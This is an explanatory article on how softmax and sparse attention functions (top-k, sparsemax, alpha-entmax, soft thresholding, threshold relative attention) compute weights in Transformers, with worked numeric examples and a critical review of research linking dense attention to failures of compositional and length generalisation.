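# Softmax attention, sparse attention and compositional generalisation in Transformers

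## How attention combines tokens, and what compositional generalisation means

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or other data as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and combines information between them using an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. Standard attention lets every available token influence the result, however slightly. Some researchers think this mixing helps explain why Transformers can fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, and they have proposed forms of attention that exclude some tokens entirely. Whether they are right depends partly on how attention computes its mixture and partly on what counts as a new combination.

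### From scores to a weighted average

Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in images, patches. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The original Transformer used 512 numbers per token. Attention by itself does not account for token order, so the model also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates the token's vector using the vectors of other tokens.

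Inside an attention layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the model takes that token's query and computes its dot product with every token's key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing the dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, gives the score, also called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights that add up to 1:

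weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The output for the token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the complete operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

This example uses invented numbers to show how attention updates "key", the last token in the phrase "the red key". Here d_k is 4, so √d_k is 2, and the query for "key" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

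| Token | Key vector | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (−1, −1) |
| red | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| key | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

The output is 0.090 × (−1, −1) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1), or about (0.575, 0.155). Most of it comes from "red", as it should if the layer is meant to attach a colour to an object. But "the" lowers both numbers. If its weight were exactly zero, and "red" and "key" kept the same relative weights, the output would be (0.731, 0.269).

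Softmax cannot give a token a weight of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. Lowering the score of "the" from 0 to −10 cuts its weight to about 4.5 millionths, and a lower score would cut it further but never to zero. (A computer may round an extremely small weight to zero, but only because its precision is limited.) *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes this as a limitation of softmax wherever a sparse distribution is wanted. Weights like these are usually called *dense*. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) uses the term for attention over images, where softmax gives some weight even to irrelevant regions.

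The one standard exception is the mask used in language models that predict the next token. These models must not use later tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of those positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The mask depends only on position, and all the remaining tokens still receive positive weights.

A Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The original model had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each. It joined the heads' outputs into one vector and added that to the token's existing vector, which kept the old information alongside the new mixture. A small feed-forward network then processed each token separately before the next layer. The encoder, which read the input, had six such layers. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging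 reduces "effective resolution", and they offered multiple heads as the remedy, since different heads can concentrate on different tokens. Other heads and layers may therefore make up for some of the mixing in a single head.

### Temperature and entropy

Softmax weights can be spread out or concentrated, and the usual control is the temperature, a positive number by which the model divides every score before applying softmax. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. Entropy measures the result. For weights w₁ to wₙ it is

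H = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + wₙ ln wₙ)

which is 0 when one token holds all the weight and ln n, its maximum, when all n tokens share the weight equally. Because the maximum grows with the number of tokens, researchers often divide by it. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does so for image models, which gives a figure near 0 for concentrated attention and near 1 for uniform attention whatever the number of patches. For the three scores in the example, temperature has this effect:

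| Temperature | Weight of "the" | Weight of "red" | Weight of "key" | Entropy ÷ ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 0.001 |

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that the entropy of the attention weights changes with temperature T at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, computed with those weights, divided by T³. This variance is positive unless all the scores are equal, so raising the temperature always raises the entropy except when the weights are already uniform.

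Attention divides the dot product of a query and a key by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, its standard deviation is 8, which is large enough for softmax to put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients used to train the network then become extremely small, so they scaled the scores down.

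A softmax model can learn very sharp attention by producing large gaps between scores, and in practice the smallest weights may hardly matter. *PLADIS* (2025), a study of image generators, reports that softmax at very low temperature looks almost identical to a sparse function, except that its weights stay above zero. All the weight moves to the highest-scoring token (or is split between tied ones) only in the limit as the temperature falls to zero. Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, but not whether they are on the right tokens.

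### New combinations, longer inputs and ordinary test accuracy

Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts and rules that appeared separately in training. For example, a model that learns to match phrases with pictures might train on "red ball" and "blue key", then be tested on "red key", a new pairing of familiar words.

Those two phrases alone would make a poor test, though, because "red" would occur only with "ball" and nothing would show which of the two words names a colour. A fair training set also needs phrases such as "red cup" and "blue ball", which show the role of each word, but it must never pair "red" with "key". *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) bases its test on this principle, using two words that never occur together in training but whose combination is plausible given the rest of the data. The paper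 also points out that any model that succeeds on unseen sentences must be recombining something, so the interesting question is whether its parts and rules match the ones that generated the data.

Ordinary test accuracy is a weaker measure of compositional generalisation because researchers usually set test examples aside at random. The test data then come from the same distribution as the training data, and most kinds of combination appear in both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes that language processing research relied on random splits for decades, and that models with near-perfect scores on them can fail drastically when a test requires another kind of generalisation.

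In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. The models scored 90 to 100% on new strings when the sequence of functions had appeared in training, but some scored 0% on new sequences of the same functions. The 0% scores came in a demanding setting, where each function was an arbitrary one-to-one table of letters and the model learned only from final answers. Models that also learned from the intermediate results did almost perfectly. The paper also proposes a stricter definition of novelty, under which a combination is new only if it produces a mapping from input to output that no training combination produced. For example, adding a step that leaves the string unchanged creates a new sequence but not a new mapping, so success on that sequence proves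 little.

Length generalisation is a different ability, the correct handling of inputs longer than any in training. For example, a model trained on phrases naming one or two objects might be tested on a list of ten in which every pair of colour and object is familiar. Hupkes and colleagues call this ability productivity and the recombining of known parts systematicity, and they test productivity by dividing the data by length. Pruthi and colleagues likewise separate tests with the same number of functions from tests with a different number. The distinction matters for attention because a longer input adds terms to the sum in the denominator of every softmax weight, whereas a new combination of the same length does not change the number of terms. An explanation of failure based on the growing number of tokens therefore applies to long inputs, and it needs a further step to explain failure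 on a new combination such as "red key".

The two abilities are still hard to separate completely. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, conjecture that a sentence of unseen length always puts at least one word in a grammatical position that is new for it. SCAN, a widely used benchmark of 20,910 commands to be translated into actions, has a separate split for each kind of test. One split is random, one reserves the longer action sequences for testing, and one tests combinations of a word that appeared only on its own in training. The first recurrent networks tested on SCAN were almost perfect on the random split and very poor on the other two.

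The term "systematic generalisation" is also used in more than one sense. It goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone able to understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that the neural networks of the time did not explain why. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) defines it as handling unseen samples correctly by recombining seen ones, and notes that work on language often calls this compositional generalisation. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) uses the term more broadly, to include producing longer outputs. People in its experiment gave the rule-following answer in 80.7% of cases overall, and in 72.5% of cases where the output was longer than any they had studied. A single "systematicity" score can therefore mix the ability to recombine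 familiar parts with the ability to produce longer outputs.

The term "compositional generalisation" also covers tests of very different difficulty. Vegner and colleagues revive a scale Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. At the weak level, a system handles new combinations only if each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. At the strong level, it handles words in positions they never occupied in training. Handling "red key" requires only the weak level if training contained other phrases with "red" first and "key" second. Vegner and colleagues also stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about how a mind represents sentences, while nearly all benchmarks measure behaviour, so a high score does not show how the model reached it.

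### Two meanings of "sparse attention"

"Sparse attention" most often means a way to save computation. Attention over n tokens needs n² scores, which is 100 million for 10,000 tokens. If each token attends only to a neighbourhood of 100, the number falls to 1 million. Vaswani and colleagues already had this saving in mind for very long sequences. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) lists the common fixed patterns: a window around each token, separate blocks, regular strides, random positions, and a few "global" tokens that connect to everything. The designer chooses the pattern in advance, and it stays the same whatever the tokens mean.

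In the other kind of sparse attention, which tokens get zero weight depends on their content and can change with every query. Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores for each query and discards the rest. The α-entmax functions, described in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), give exactly zero weight to every score below a threshold and approach softmax as α approaches 1.

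Ram and colleagues compared dense, fixed-pattern and top-k attention on eight small tasks, keeping the rest of the model the same. Top-k attention usually learned faster than dense attention. It reached 95% training accuracy after 6 passes through the data on one task, where dense attention took 53, and after 121 on another, where dense attention took 167. Fixed patterns brought no consistent gain. The test sequences were of the same kind and length as the training sequences, so the results are evidence about learning speed but not about generalisation to new combinations or longer inputs.

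Selecting tokens by content can also save computation. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) covers the case where a model skips some tokens when it generates text. If the skipped tokens have a total weight of δ, and no value vector is longer than B, the output changes by at most 2Bδ. In the example above, skipping "the" discards a weight of 0.090, so the bound on the change is 0.255, and the actual change is about 0.193. Under softmax, δ is never zero, so skipping a token is always an approximation. With α-entmax, a model can skip every token whose weight is zero and get exactly the same output.

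The argument about compositional generalisation concerns sparse attention in which the tokens' content determines which weights are zero. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* that softmax's dense weights cause "indiscriminate global mixing of information", which keeps a model from representing how its input is put together. Limiting attention to a fixed window would not answer their objection, because every token inside the window would still get a weight above zero, whether or not it was relevant.

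## How sparse alternatives compute attention weights

Sparse attention that selects tokens by content usually keeps the first half of the attention calculation. Queries and keys produce scores as before, and what changes is the step from scores to weights. Suppose a query gives three tokens the scores 1.5, 1 and 0. Softmax and four alternatives turn them into these weights:

| Method | Score 1.5 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Sum |
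|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 | 1 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 1 |
| α-entmax with α = 1.5 | 0.671 | 0.324 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Sparsemax (α-entmax with α = 2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft thresholding by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

α-entmax with α = 1.5 leaves the third token a weight of 0.005, so a function that can produce zeros does not always do so. Soft thresholding gives weights that add up to 1.5, which means its output is no longer an average of the value vectors.

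### Keeping the highest scores

Top-k attention sets all but the k highest scores to minus infinity before it applies softmax. With k = 2, the first token's weight is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(1)), or 4.48 / 7.20, which is 0.622. The first token gets 1.65 times the weight of the second, as it does under ordinary softmax, because dropping the third token only removes a term from the denominator.

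The number k stays the same whether one token is relevant or fifty are. The weights can also jump. As the third score rises from 0 to 0.99, the weights don't change, but at 1.01 it overtakes the second score, and a weight of about 0.38 moves from the second token to the third all at once. In *AdaSplash-2*, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) give these jumps as a reason why top-k can be unstable in training. They did not test this, and in the small-task comparison by Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, top-k attention usually learned faster than dense attention.

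### Thresholds that depend on the scores

Martins and Astudillo defined sparsemax as a projection. Among all sets of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, it picks the one closest to the scores in ordinary straight-line distance. The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

weight of token i = max(sᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ has to make the weights add up to 1. The algorithm sorts the scores from highest to lowest and finds the largest k at which 1 + k × (the k-th highest score) is greater than the sum of the k highest scores. Then τ is that sum minus 1, divided by k. In the example, k = 1 passes (2.5 > 1.5), k = 2 passes (3 > 2.5) and k = 3 fails (1 < 2.5). So τ = (2.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.75, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

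Adding 10 to every score would raise the threshold τ by 10 and leave the weights unchanged. Softmax weights also stay the same under such a shift. A token gets zero weight when its score is far enough below the others, however high or low the scores are overall, and at least one token always gets a nonzero weight.

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, α-entmax. For α above 1 the weights are

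weight of token i = max((α − 1)sᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

with τ again chosen so that they add up to 1. Setting α = 2 gives sparsemax, and softmax is the limit at α = 1. Every member of the family maximises the weighted average of the scores plus a measure of how spread out the weights are. For softmax that measure is the ordinary entropy, which rises infinitely steeply as a weight leaves zero, so it always pays to give a token a little weight. For α above 1 it is a variant called Tsallis entropy, which rises at a finite rate, and a token with a low enough score is then not worth any weight at all.

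With α = 1.5 the formula becomes max(sᵢ/2 − τ, 0)². A general way to find τ is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it. If n is the number of tokens and m is α − 1 times the highest score, τ lies between m − 1 and m − n^(1 − α), which are −0.25 and 0.173 in the example. The weights must sum to 1, and their sum falls as τ rises. The first midpoint, −0.039, gives a sum of 0.914, so τ must be lower. The next, −0.144, gives 1.236, so τ must be higher. Further steps converge on τ ≈ −0.069 and the weights 0.671, 0.324 and 0.005.

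The third token gets a nonzero weight because half its score is 0, which is slightly above the threshold. If its score were −0.15, its weight would be exactly zero. Doubling all three scores also makes it zero, giving weights of 0.831, 0.169 and 0. Whether α-entmax produces zeros in practice therefore depends on both α and how far apart the model's learned scores are.

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes α = 1.5 as a sensible starting point. A Transformer has too many heads to tune α by trial and error in each, so the paper derives how the weights change with α so that training can adjust α separately for every head. Some heads can then become sparser while others stay close to softmax.

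### Scaling the scores with input length

A fixed α and a fixed temperature may not suit inputs of every length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* argues this using scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n), from about 5.8σ for 64 tokens to about 9.4σ for 65,536. The paper concludes that α-entmax with a fixed scale concentrates too much as inputs grow and may ignore tokens that matter. This argument considers only the full range of scores. The highest scores also get closer together as n grows, so the number of tokens with nonzero weight can rise even while their share of the input falls.

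Adaptive-Scalable Entmax (ASEntmax), the paper's remedy, multiplies all the scores by a learned factor before applying α-entmax:

weights = α-entmax((δ + β(ln n)^γ) × scores)

In the experiments, δ is 1 and α is 1.5. Two learned projections in each head compute β and γ from the attending token's vector, so the factor can vary between heads and queries. β is never negative, because a negative factor could reverse the order of the scores. As the input grows, a positive γ sharpens attention and a negative γ makes the added scaling fade. With β = 0, the method reduces to ordinary α-entmax.

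With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, for example, the factor is 3.08 at 64 tokens, and scores of 1.5, 1 and 0 (with the remaining tokens far below them) produce weights of 0.957, 0.043 and 0. At 1,024 tokens the factor is 4.47, and the same scores give the first token all the weight. With δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, the factor instead cancels the growth in the range of normally distributed scores.

To test whether heads would use this flexibility, the researchers trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 5 billion tokens and let each head learn its own scaling. The heads learned clearly different patterns. A simpler rule, δ + β ln n, fitted many of them poorly, and adding the power γ improved the fit. An earlier method, Scalable-Softmax, also scales scores by the logarithm of the length, but it learns one global parameter instead of one per head.

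Position affects which tokens get nonzero weight, because most Transformers build position into the scores. ALiBi, a common scheme, subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance. This produces a smooth preference for recent tokens under softmax and a window with a hard edge under α-entmax. If all tokens match the query equally well and the penalty is 0.5 per step, α-entmax with α = 1.5 gives weight to the four nearest tokens, counting the current one, and exactly zero to the rest. By default, ASEntmax models use ALiBi in half of their heads and no position term in the other half, which can therefore pick out distant tokens by content.

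### Thresholds that do not depend on the other scores

Chen and colleagues replace softmax with soft thresholding, which shrinks each score towards zero by a set amount ξ:

weight of token i = sign(sᵢ) × max(|sᵢ| − ξ, 0)

With ξ = 0.5, the scores 1.5, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. Sparsemax also subtracts a number and sets negative results to zero, but it recalculates that number for each set of scores, whereas the designer fixes ξ. Adding 1 to every score changes the result to 2, 1.5 and 0.5, with no zeros left. A score below −0.5 stays negative, so a token with a score of −2 gets a weight of −1.5 and the model subtracts 1.5 times that token's value vector. Since the weights need not add up to 1, the size of the output can vary widely. In their tests on symbolic puzzles, Chen and colleagues applied root-mean-square normalisation to the attention activations of all the models they compared.

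Soft thresholding uses a fixed threshold, so it can remove every token. If a query is all zeros, all its scores are zero. Softmax then gives each token the same weight and returns the average of the values, while soft thresholding gives every token zero weight and returns zero. Chen and colleagues rely on this property because their model starts with a blank query for the answer it has to produce and fills it in using attention weights from worked examples.

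Small changes in the threshold ξ can substantially change how many attention weights are zero. On image puzzles, Chen and colleagues measured 18.5% zeros at ξ = 0.003, 57.8% at 0.01, about 90% at 0.03 and 99.4% at 0.3. These thresholds suit that model's scores, and a model with larger scores would need larger thresholds.

Threshold Relative Attention (TRA; Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed threshold of zero to remove irrelevant keys before it measures distance. It is designed for queries that depend first on content and then on position, such as "find the most recent instruction to write". Standard attention adds a position term to the content score, so a strong preference for nearby tokens may lift an irrelevant neighbour above a relevant token further back.

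The removal step is a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Keys whose score is zero or lower drop out. TRA then gives each surviving key a distance by counting survivors from right to left, starting from the most recent. Opper and colleagues illustrate this with four tokens, where each row is a query and the four digits stand for keys 1 to 4:

| Query | Key survives (1) or not (0) | Distance counted over survivors |
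|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 2 1 0 |
| Token 4 | 1 0 1 0 | 2 0 1 0 |

In the last row, key 1 is three places back but has a distance of 2, because key 2 dropped out and is not counted.

TRA uses a forget gate to adjust each key's score according to its distance from the query. For each query, the model computes a number δ between 0 and 1 from the token's own vector (unrelated to the δ in ASEntmax), and a key at distance d gets the factor δ^d. TRA adds the logarithm of this factor to the key's score and applies softmax over the remaining keys. Distance has little effect when δ is near 1, while the most recent remaining key is favoured when δ is near 0.

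If three tokens have the same scores as before, 1.5, 1 and 0 in that order, and the third is the query, the ReLU removes the third token and the other two have distances 2 and 1. With a gate of 0.5, their factors are 0.25 and 0.5, and the weights are 0.452, 0.548 and 0. The second token now gets more weight than the first, despite its lower score. Inserting ten irrelevant tokens between the first two would not change these weights, because TRA would not count the new tokens. A method that counted every token would put the first one at distance 12 and cut its factor from 0.25 to about 0.0002. Opper and colleagues therefore expected TRA to help mainly when inputs become longer, and their experiments mostly test that.

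TRA can also remove every key for a query. A softmax over equally low scores would then spread the weight evenly over all positions, including later tokens that should be masked. The published code prevents this by setting all the weights for that query to zero.

### Learning when a token has no weight

Training adjusts a network using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the error. Under softmax, a small increase in a token's score raises its weight w by roughly w(1 − w) times that increase. For the third token in the example, this factor is 0.107. If softmax wrongly gives a relevant token a low weight, training can still raise its score, but the gradient becomes very small when the weight is tiny.

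Sparsemax passes gradients only to tokens with nonzero weight. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Raising the first score by 0.1 changes the first two weights to 0.8 and 0.2, but a small change to the third score has no effect on the output, and neither does any change to the third token's value vector. If the third token is the relevant one, this query therefore provides no gradient to raise its score directly. The token can regain weight only if its score changes for other reasons. This does happen, because all tokens share the same query and key matrices, which training also adjusts for other pairs.

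α-entmax has the same blind spot below its threshold but a gentler edge. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that its first derivatives are continuous for α below 2, so at α = 1.5 a weight fades to zero smoothly, whereas sparsemax has a kink there. In the example, the third token's weight of 0.005 rises by 0.066 for each unit of score. A softmax token with the same weight would gain only about 0.005. A token just above the threshold therefore gets a stronger signal than softmax would give it, and a token below gets none. *DashAttention* (2026), which uses α-entmax to choose the chunks of text a model should read closely, prefers it to a separate cut-off step for this reason: changes in score near the boundary show up in the weights.

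Top-k and TRA do have such a cut-off. In TRA, when a key's score rises from 0 to just above 0, its weight jumps from 0 to a sizeable value. If the other keys score 1.5 and 1 and the gate is near 1, its weight jumps to 0.122. Opper and colleagues found that dropout, the random deletion of some numbers during training, was crucial at this step to avoid spikes in their language models' training error.

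*Elastic Threshold Attention* (Haris, Li and Karimzadehgan, 2026) computes a threshold from each query and, during training, pulls scores below it towards zero instead of minus infinity. Every token keeps some weight, so attention is dense during training, and the model skips low-scoring tokens only when it generates text. In a comparison at 1.45 billion parameters, an otherwise identical model trained with hard removal had 16.6% higher perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next token) and kept 1.84 times as many tokens.

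Missing gradients only partly explain that penalty. To save time, the system reads its memory in blocks, so it also loads the low-scoring tokens that share a block with a useful one. The hard-removal model had never learned to handle those tokens because training had excluded them. The result is evidence against combining hard removal with block reading, but it is weaker evidence about methods that apply the same exact zeros in training and in use.

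### The cost of finding the zeros

Softmax is fast to compute because its denominator is a sum that can be computed in one pass over the scores. The threshold in α-entmax depends on which tokens get nonzero weight, which isn't known in advance. For α = 1.5 and α = 2, sorting the scores gives the exact threshold, but sorting is slow on GPUs. Bisection avoids the sort but needs a new pass over the scores for each guess at the threshold.

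*AdaSplash* (2025) reduced the number of passes with a solver that combines interval halving with a faster-converging method. Gonçalves and colleagues reduced it further. They shift the scaled scores so that the highest equals 1, which means only scores between 0 and 1 can get nonzero weight, and count how many of these fall into each of eight bins. The threshold estimated from these counts is never too high and is off by less than the width of one bin, so one or two more passes are usually enough.

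On a single graphics card, each training step with their implementation was at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2, a highly optimised version of softmax attention, once more than about 60% of the blocks in the score table were entirely zero. At the highest sparsity it was more than twice as fast. The forward calculation is slower at short lengths because of the extra passes. Most of the gain comes from the backward calculation, because removed tokens have no gradient to compute, though the missing gradients also make learning harder. ASEntmax only rescales the scores, so it can use the same code unchanged.

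Top-k, soft thresholding and TRA avoid the search for a threshold, but in their basic form they still compute a score for every pair of tokens. Chen and colleagues, like Opper and colleagues, use zero weights to change what the model computes, not to speed it up.

When generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reads them back for each new token. Ordinary α-entmax has to read the whole store to determine which weights are zero. Duarte and colleagues divide the store into pages and keep a short statistical summary of the keys in each one. They use the summaries to estimate the score threshold below which a token gets zero weight, and the model then loads only the pages likely to contain a token above it. This ran up to 5.5 times as fast as α-entmax over the full store and up to 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention. The method can miss a token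 that should have nonzero weight, which makes the output inexact.

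## The argument that softmax mixes information indiscriminately

Chen and colleagues see two weaknesses in standard attention on compositional tasks. Softmax's dense weights mix information from the whole input, which makes the structure of that input hard to represent. Attention also lacks an explicit way to take a rule from one example and reuse it on another. They state the first weakness in two sentences and do not derive it. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to have four steps:

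1. Softmax gives every token a weight above zero.
2. Every output therefore contains a little of every token.
3. The model's representation of a part, such as "red", therefore changes with whatever else is in the input.
4. A part learned in some contexts therefore fails in new ones, so the model cannot recombine what it knows.

The first step is mathematically true, except for masked positions and rounding. The other steps depend on how much the irrelevant tokens contribute, and "above zero" could mean a tiny amount or a large one.

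Chen and colleagues do work through one case, the blank query from which their model starts. Softmax returns a plain average for it, which looks like a blur when the inputs are images. Soft thresholding returns zero, which they acknowledge is no more informative, and the model has an answer only once it adds the attention weights from the worked examples. Starting from zero does help, because with softmax the plain average would remain in the result after those weights were added. But a query of zeros is a special case. The original Transformer adds a position vector to every token, even a blank one, and in a model with several layers the average from the first layer normally gives the second a nonzero query.

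They also offer a proof that a weighted sum of the examples' attention weights can reconstruct the answer. It assumes that every token the answer needs has a nonzero weight in at least one example, which is not enough. If the only example gives two tokens the weights 1 and 1, no multiple of those weights gives 1 and 0. The proof also makes no use of sparsity, so it would apply to dense weights too.

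### How much weight leaks to irrelevant tokens

A token with a positive weight can still add nothing to the output, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors and that token's value vector may be zero. Such a token does reduce the other tokens' weights, which shortens the output vector without changing its direction.

Where the value vectors are not zero, the leak depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose one relevant token leads n − 1 rivals, all with the same score, by a gap of δ. Its exponential is e^δ times as large as each of theirs, so the rivals together receive this share of the weight:

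(n − 1) / (n − 1 + e^δ)

| Gap δ | Rivals' share, 10 tokens | Rivals' share, 100 tokens | Rivals' share, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 14% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 20% | 71% |
| 8 | 0.30% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.45% | 4.3% |

For a given minimum gap, the rivals get the most combined weight when their scores are equal, because any rival further behind gets less. *SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit while arguing for a replacement for softmax, and treats a gap of about 4 as enough for the output to collapse onto one token. That threshold is roughly right for a handful of tokens, but among 100 tokens the rivals can still get 64% of the weight.

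A softmax head may put a great deal of its weight on irrelevant tokens or almost none, depending on the gap between the relevant token's score and the others'. To keep the irrelevant share at 1%, the gap must be ln(99(n − 1)), which is 9.2 for n = 100 tokens and 11.5 for 1,000. A model can learn gaps of that size, but a gap that suits short inputs lets more weight go to irrelevant tokens on long ones, a length problem known as dispersion.

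A new combination of the same length, however, swaps tokens without adding any. With 100 tokens and a gap of 6, the rivals together hold 20% of the weight, or about 0.2% each. If the new combination replaces one rival with another that has the same score, and no value vector is longer than B, the output moves by at most 0.4% of B. The rest of the leak is unchanged from training, so later layers have had the chance to adjust to it.

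An unfamiliar combination may change the scores themselves. Suppose a model that has never seen "red" with "key" gives the wrong noun a score of 2 and the right one a score of 1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Sparsemax gives them 1 and 0, which removes the right noun. Exact zeros help when the scores rank the tokens correctly but lie too close together. They don't help when the ranking is wrong, and they can make the mistake harder for later layers to correct.

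### A theorem about independent segments

Step 3, the claim that a part's representation changes with its context, has a precise version. Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, considers an input made of two segments, w₁ followed by w₂. A network is "segment-independently compositional" if it meets three conditions:

- The output for the whole input is a combination of the outputs for the two segments.
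- The network computes the output for a segment from that segment alone.
- Combining the outputs adds no interaction, so the positions that belong to w₁ depend only on the output for w₁.

Sargsyan proves that a network with at least one softmax attention layer over the full input does not meet this definition if there are at least two possible symbols and the parameters are generic. "Generic" excludes special settings, such as an all-zero value matrix, which would remove attention from the calculation. In the proof, the attention layer's output at any position in w₁ is a sum over the tokens of w₁ plus a sum over the tokens of w₂. Changing a token in w₂ changes its key and value, which changes the second sum and therefore the output inside w₁.

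The theorem assumes no particular task or data, but it does require attention to run across both segments. Sargsyan notes that the result fails if a mask restricts w₁ to itself, but that such a mask also removes the global context that attention is meant to provide. The usual mask in a language model blocks attention from the earlier segment to the later one, but still lets the later segment attend to the earlier one.

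Meeting the definition is often undesirable. In "Anna bought a red key. It opened the door", a model that handled each sentence separately could not work out what "it" refers to. The definition suits tasks in which the segments are independent, but segments of language rarely are.

The theorem also concerns exact independence, so any influence across the boundary, however small, violates the definition. With 100 tokens and a gap of 10, all the irrelevant tokens together hold 0.45% of the weight, which violates the definition but may not change any answers. Sargsyan also notes that training can make the influence small but not zero, and that a Transformer may still approximate compositional behaviour on its training distribution. Beyond the training length, nothing guarantees that the influence stays small, and Sargsyan leaves open whether performance then falls smoothly, abruptly or not at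 all.

The theorem also does not identify sparse attention as the solution. An α-entmax layer can assign weights of exactly zero, but it separates two segments on a given input only if every attention score between them falls below the threshold, and with generic parameters some scores on some inputs will not. Sargsyan instead proposes a separate small network for each symbol, with a decoder that concatenates their outputs.

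Sargsyan also states a weaker theorem, that no softmax Transformer, whatever its parameters, can both treat segments independently and give identical outputs to equivalent words. In the tasks, each symbol stands for a loop around a surface, and the network has to draw the path that a word describes. Two words are equivalent if their paths can be deformed into each other. On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, going round one way and then the other (ab) is equivalent to the reverse order (ba). The proof assumes that a changed key always changes the output, which is false when the value matrix is zero, so here too the claim needs generic parameters. The comparison with the decoder that joins separate outputs is also uneven, because that decoder only has to draw paths for ab and ba that can be deformed into each other. It would also fail if the paths had to be identical.

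The proof assistant Agda checked the abstract core of the argument, which is that no decoder can keep segments separate while every token influences every output. The formal proof assumes that softmax weights are positive, which links the result to softmax.

Sargsyan trained several decoders on words of one or two symbols and tested them on words of up to ten, so the experiments mainly measure length generalisation. In one task, each symbol stood for one of two circles that touch at a point. On words of ten symbols, the average error per segment was 0.054 for the joined decoder and 0.537 for the Transformer. The joined decoder drew every segment closer to the correct circle than to the other one, while the Transformer did so for 14% of segments.

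Those figures are poor evidence about softmax. The Transformer scored only 33% on words of two symbols, a length it had trained on, so it had not learned the task. The training objective ignored the order of the points, and ab and ba produce the same set of points, so it did not teach the Transformer to draw the circles in the right order. The joined decoder had the order built in. Sargsyan did not test any decoder with sparse attention, so we don't know how much of the gap exact zeros would close.

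### What one layer cannot compose

If step 4 is right, softmax should prevent a model from combining what it has learned. *Strassen Attention* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) proves that some softmax models cannot compose functions. In the task, the input lists the values of two functions, g and h, which both map the numbers 1 to n to numbers in the same range. It then gives a number x, and the model has to output h(g(x)).

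With n = 3, for example, the input might be 3, 1, 2 (the values of g), then 2, 3, 1 (the values of h), then x = 1. Since g(1) = 3 and h(3) = 1, the answer is 1. The sixth token holds the answer, but the model can locate it only after reading the first token. A single attention layer scores all the tokens at once, using a query that does not yet contain g(x).

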